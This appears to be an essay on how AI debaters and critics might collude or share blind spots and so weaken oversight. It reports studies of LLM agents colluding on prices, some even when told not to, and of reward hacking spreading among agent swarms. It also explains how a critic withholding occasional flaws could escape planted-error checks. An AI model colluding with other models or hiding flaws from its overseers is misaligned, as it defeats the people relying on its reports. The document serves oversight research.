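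Two copies of one model are more likely than two unrelated agents to have the same goals, since the same training produced both. They may also be able to cooperate without an agreement, because each can predict that the other will respond to the same situation in the same way. Self-play makes opponents equal in skill but doesn't make their goals differ. Eric Drexler, in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), argues that such cooperation is fragile and that developers can make it harder by using systems with different origins and competing tasks, and by limiting their contact and shared history.

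Nobody knows whether current models have outside goals strong enough to matter here. A model in training also doesn't weigh reward against those goals in the way the formula suggests. Training strengthens whatever earned more reward, so a habit of staying silent when speaking up would earn more should fade if such occasions are common, but it may survive if they are rare. Where no training follows, as in CourtGuard, neither side is rewarded for winning, and only their instructions make them opponents.

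Buhl and colleagues base their safety case partly on the claim that a system that does well at the debate game is mostly honest. If debaters sometimes put an outside goal ahead of winning, good results in ordinary debates would be weaker evidence of how they behave when that goal is at stake.

### Sellers who stop competing

Pricing experiments show what AI agents do when they can increase their combined earnings. Suppose two shops that sell the same oven each earn $4,000 a month at a low price and $10,000 at a high price. A shop that undercuts its rival earns $18,000 for one month, but then the rival cuts its price too and each earns $4,000 a month from then on. Compared with keeping the price high, undercutting gains $8,000 once and loses $6,000 in every later month. If the chance of another month is always above 57 percent, both shops do better by keeping the price high. They can do this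 without ever discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion.

Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that simple learning programs with no knowledge of economics could learn to collude by trial and error. The programs learned to punish a rival that cut its price and then gradually return to the higher price. Fish and colleagues (2024) found that agents based on GPT-4 also set high prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that related work extended these findings to production decisions and to dividing up a market.

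The agents' instructions differed between experiments. According to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, researchers in earlier studies told language models to seek the highest profit, but neither asked for nor prohibited collusion. Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless changes in the wording of instructions could substantially affect the prices that agents set. The newer paper reports that agents built on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, tended to collude even when told not to. In a simulated vending-machine business that Andon Labs ran in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it openly proposed common prices to its competitors.

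One objection is that a small, endlessly repeated game strongly encourages this behaviour, while real markets have more firms and more surprises. The 2026 paper replies that real markets also have features that help sellers coordinate, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons. A different limit matters more for AI oversight. The shops share an extra $12,000 a month because their customers pay it, whereas debaters whose rewards add up to a fixed total have no outside source of extra reward to share.

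A developer could accidentally give two supposed opponents a shared interest. In Elasky and colleagues' setup, for instance, critics were free to agree with the proposer. If a developer trained models in that setup and rewarded both whenever the judge accepted their shared view, both would gain from whatever made the judge approve, much as two competing shops both gain from a high price.

### Missing the same flaw

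A critic can also fail to oppose the proposer because it doesn't detect anything wrong. The judge receives no objection, just as it would if the two were working together, but they aren't, and changing the rewards won't make the critic object.

A critic is especially likely to miss flaws in the work of a copy of itself, because the copy has already removed the ones it noticed. A critic that can find 70 percent of the errors in other people's code won't necessarily find 70 percent in its copy's code, where most of the remaining errors are the kind that this model overlooks. A second look still has some value, since a model doesn't notice exactly the same things each time. Kenton and colleagues' critic was the same model as the proposer, and it still made the judge's verdicts more reliable.

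Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far the mistakes of different models overlap. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance. In a simplified version, suppose two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right 64 percent of the time and would pick the same wrong option about 1.3 percent of the time, which makes 65.3 percent agreement. If they actually agree 83 percent of the time, the score is

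(0.83 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.51,

where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option instead of only their final choices.

Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. When they trained stronger models on weaker models' labels, the stronger models tended to improve more if the two made different mistakes. Their most worrying result for oversight was that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Some of that overlap may come from faulty answer keys, because good models will all be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong.

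Later work supports this conclusion. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Kohli's panel of nine judges also had correlated errors, so it was worth only about two independent votes.

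These results come mostly from multiple-choice tests. Finding a flaw in a long piece of work is a different task, and a critic that is told where to look may notice flaws it would have missed when answering alone. Still, a developer who treats a copy's lack of objection as a second opinion is probably relying on much of the same judgment that produced the first.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also end up behaving alike by copying one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (November 2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate cheat successfully. Seeing the cheat rejected instead helped little, and the agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent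 of agents next to a cheater also cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

These agents were teammates, so they lacked the incentive of a critic that earns points for exposing cheating. But a critic has to read the proposer's work closely, so it sees every shortcut the proposer takes. If the critic comes to treat these shortcuts as normal, it may no longer count them as flaws. Vaid's experiments didn't test this. As a precaution, a developer could start each review with a fresh copy of the critic that hasn't seen earlier cheating.

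### Trying the courts' remedies on models

A court can throw out a case if the parties have no real dispute. A developer can make part of the same check before a debate begins, by confirming that the two models' rewards add up to the same total whatever happens. This is easier than discovering that two litigants are related by marriage, but the developer learns nothing from it about any goals the models may have apart from the reward. Assigning one model to attack the answer, as Williams assigned advocates, guarantees that somebody argues the other side, but the argument may still be poor. The tenant in *Johnson* had a lawyer even though the suit was collusive.

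Using a critic from another developer is closer to hiring a lawyer whom the other side didn't choose. Drexler's argument favours such a critic because it is less likely to share the proposer's goals. It is less reliable for catching mistakes the proposer overlooks, because models from different companies often make the same ones. It would be better to choose a critic by measuring which of the proposer's mistakes it catches. A somewhat weaker model that finds 35 of 100 flaws left in the proposer's work is more useful than a stronger copy of the proposer that finds 20.

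A company may not want a competitor's model to read its unreleased work, and its own model may be the best critic available. These practical obstacles can be overcome, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025 when they tested each other's public models and published the results.

An outsider exposed the collusion in *Lord v. Veazie*, and the government did so in *Johnson*. The equivalent in AI oversight would be a third model, or a human auditor, with the right to object to anything that both debaters accept. If the three models share a fixed total reward, two of them can gain together at the third's expense, so the protection that a fixed total gives to a two-player game disappears. The developer should therefore reward the objector separately and, as with critics, only for objections that turn out to be correct.

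The Texas case suggests another precaution, which is to send any objection to a point the other models agree on to a judge model that hasn't been told that they agree. The Texas judge blocked the act after hearing only from two governments that agreed. He read the outsiders' filings before he kept them out, but according to the dissent, his order left many of their arguments unanswered. A developer who lets the judge model dismiss objections that look weak would run a similar risk. The judge in Jiang and colleagues' experiment accepted nearly every answer on which two models agreed, so it would probably have dismissed most objections. None of the debate experiments by Kenton, Wells or Elasky and their colleagues included an objector, so the value of adding one is still a guess.

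A developer can plant errors in a debate to test whether the critic reports them. Courts have no close counterpart, since nobody can slip a false document into a lawsuit to test the defence. Planted errors also help to distinguish collusion from failing to notice errors. Suppose the developer puts 50 errors into various pieces of work. A critic that reviews the work alone, with points for each real error, finds 40. If the same critic reports only 20 when it faces a proposer, it is leaving out errors it can find. If it finds 20 both times, it is probably missing the others, and a different critic would help more than a different reward.

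A gap between the two figures doesn't prove collusion. The critic may have had fewer words in the debate, or the proposer may have persuaded the critic to drop a correct objection. To check for these explanations, the developer would have to give the critic the same word limit both times and read some of the exchanges.

The method is also weak at detecting a critic that only occasionally withholds flaws. A critic that withholds one in every 100 flaws it notices has about a 60 percent chance of reporting all 50 planted errors, even if it notices every one. Planted errors also resemble the mistakes a developer can imagine, which may be quite different from the cases in which two models might share an outside goal. Planted errors are much better at catching a critic that has generally stopped opposing the proposer, like a defence lawyer who recommends a guilty plea to every client.

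Collusion carries over to AI oversight in a different form. When two debaters' rewards add up to a fixed total, they lack the usual incentive to go easy on each other, and no experiment has yet shown trained debaters losing on purpose to serve a shared goal. But two similar models can unintentionally leave the same flaw unchallenged, and a judge who hears only their agreement is as badly informed as the judges in the feigned lawsuits were.
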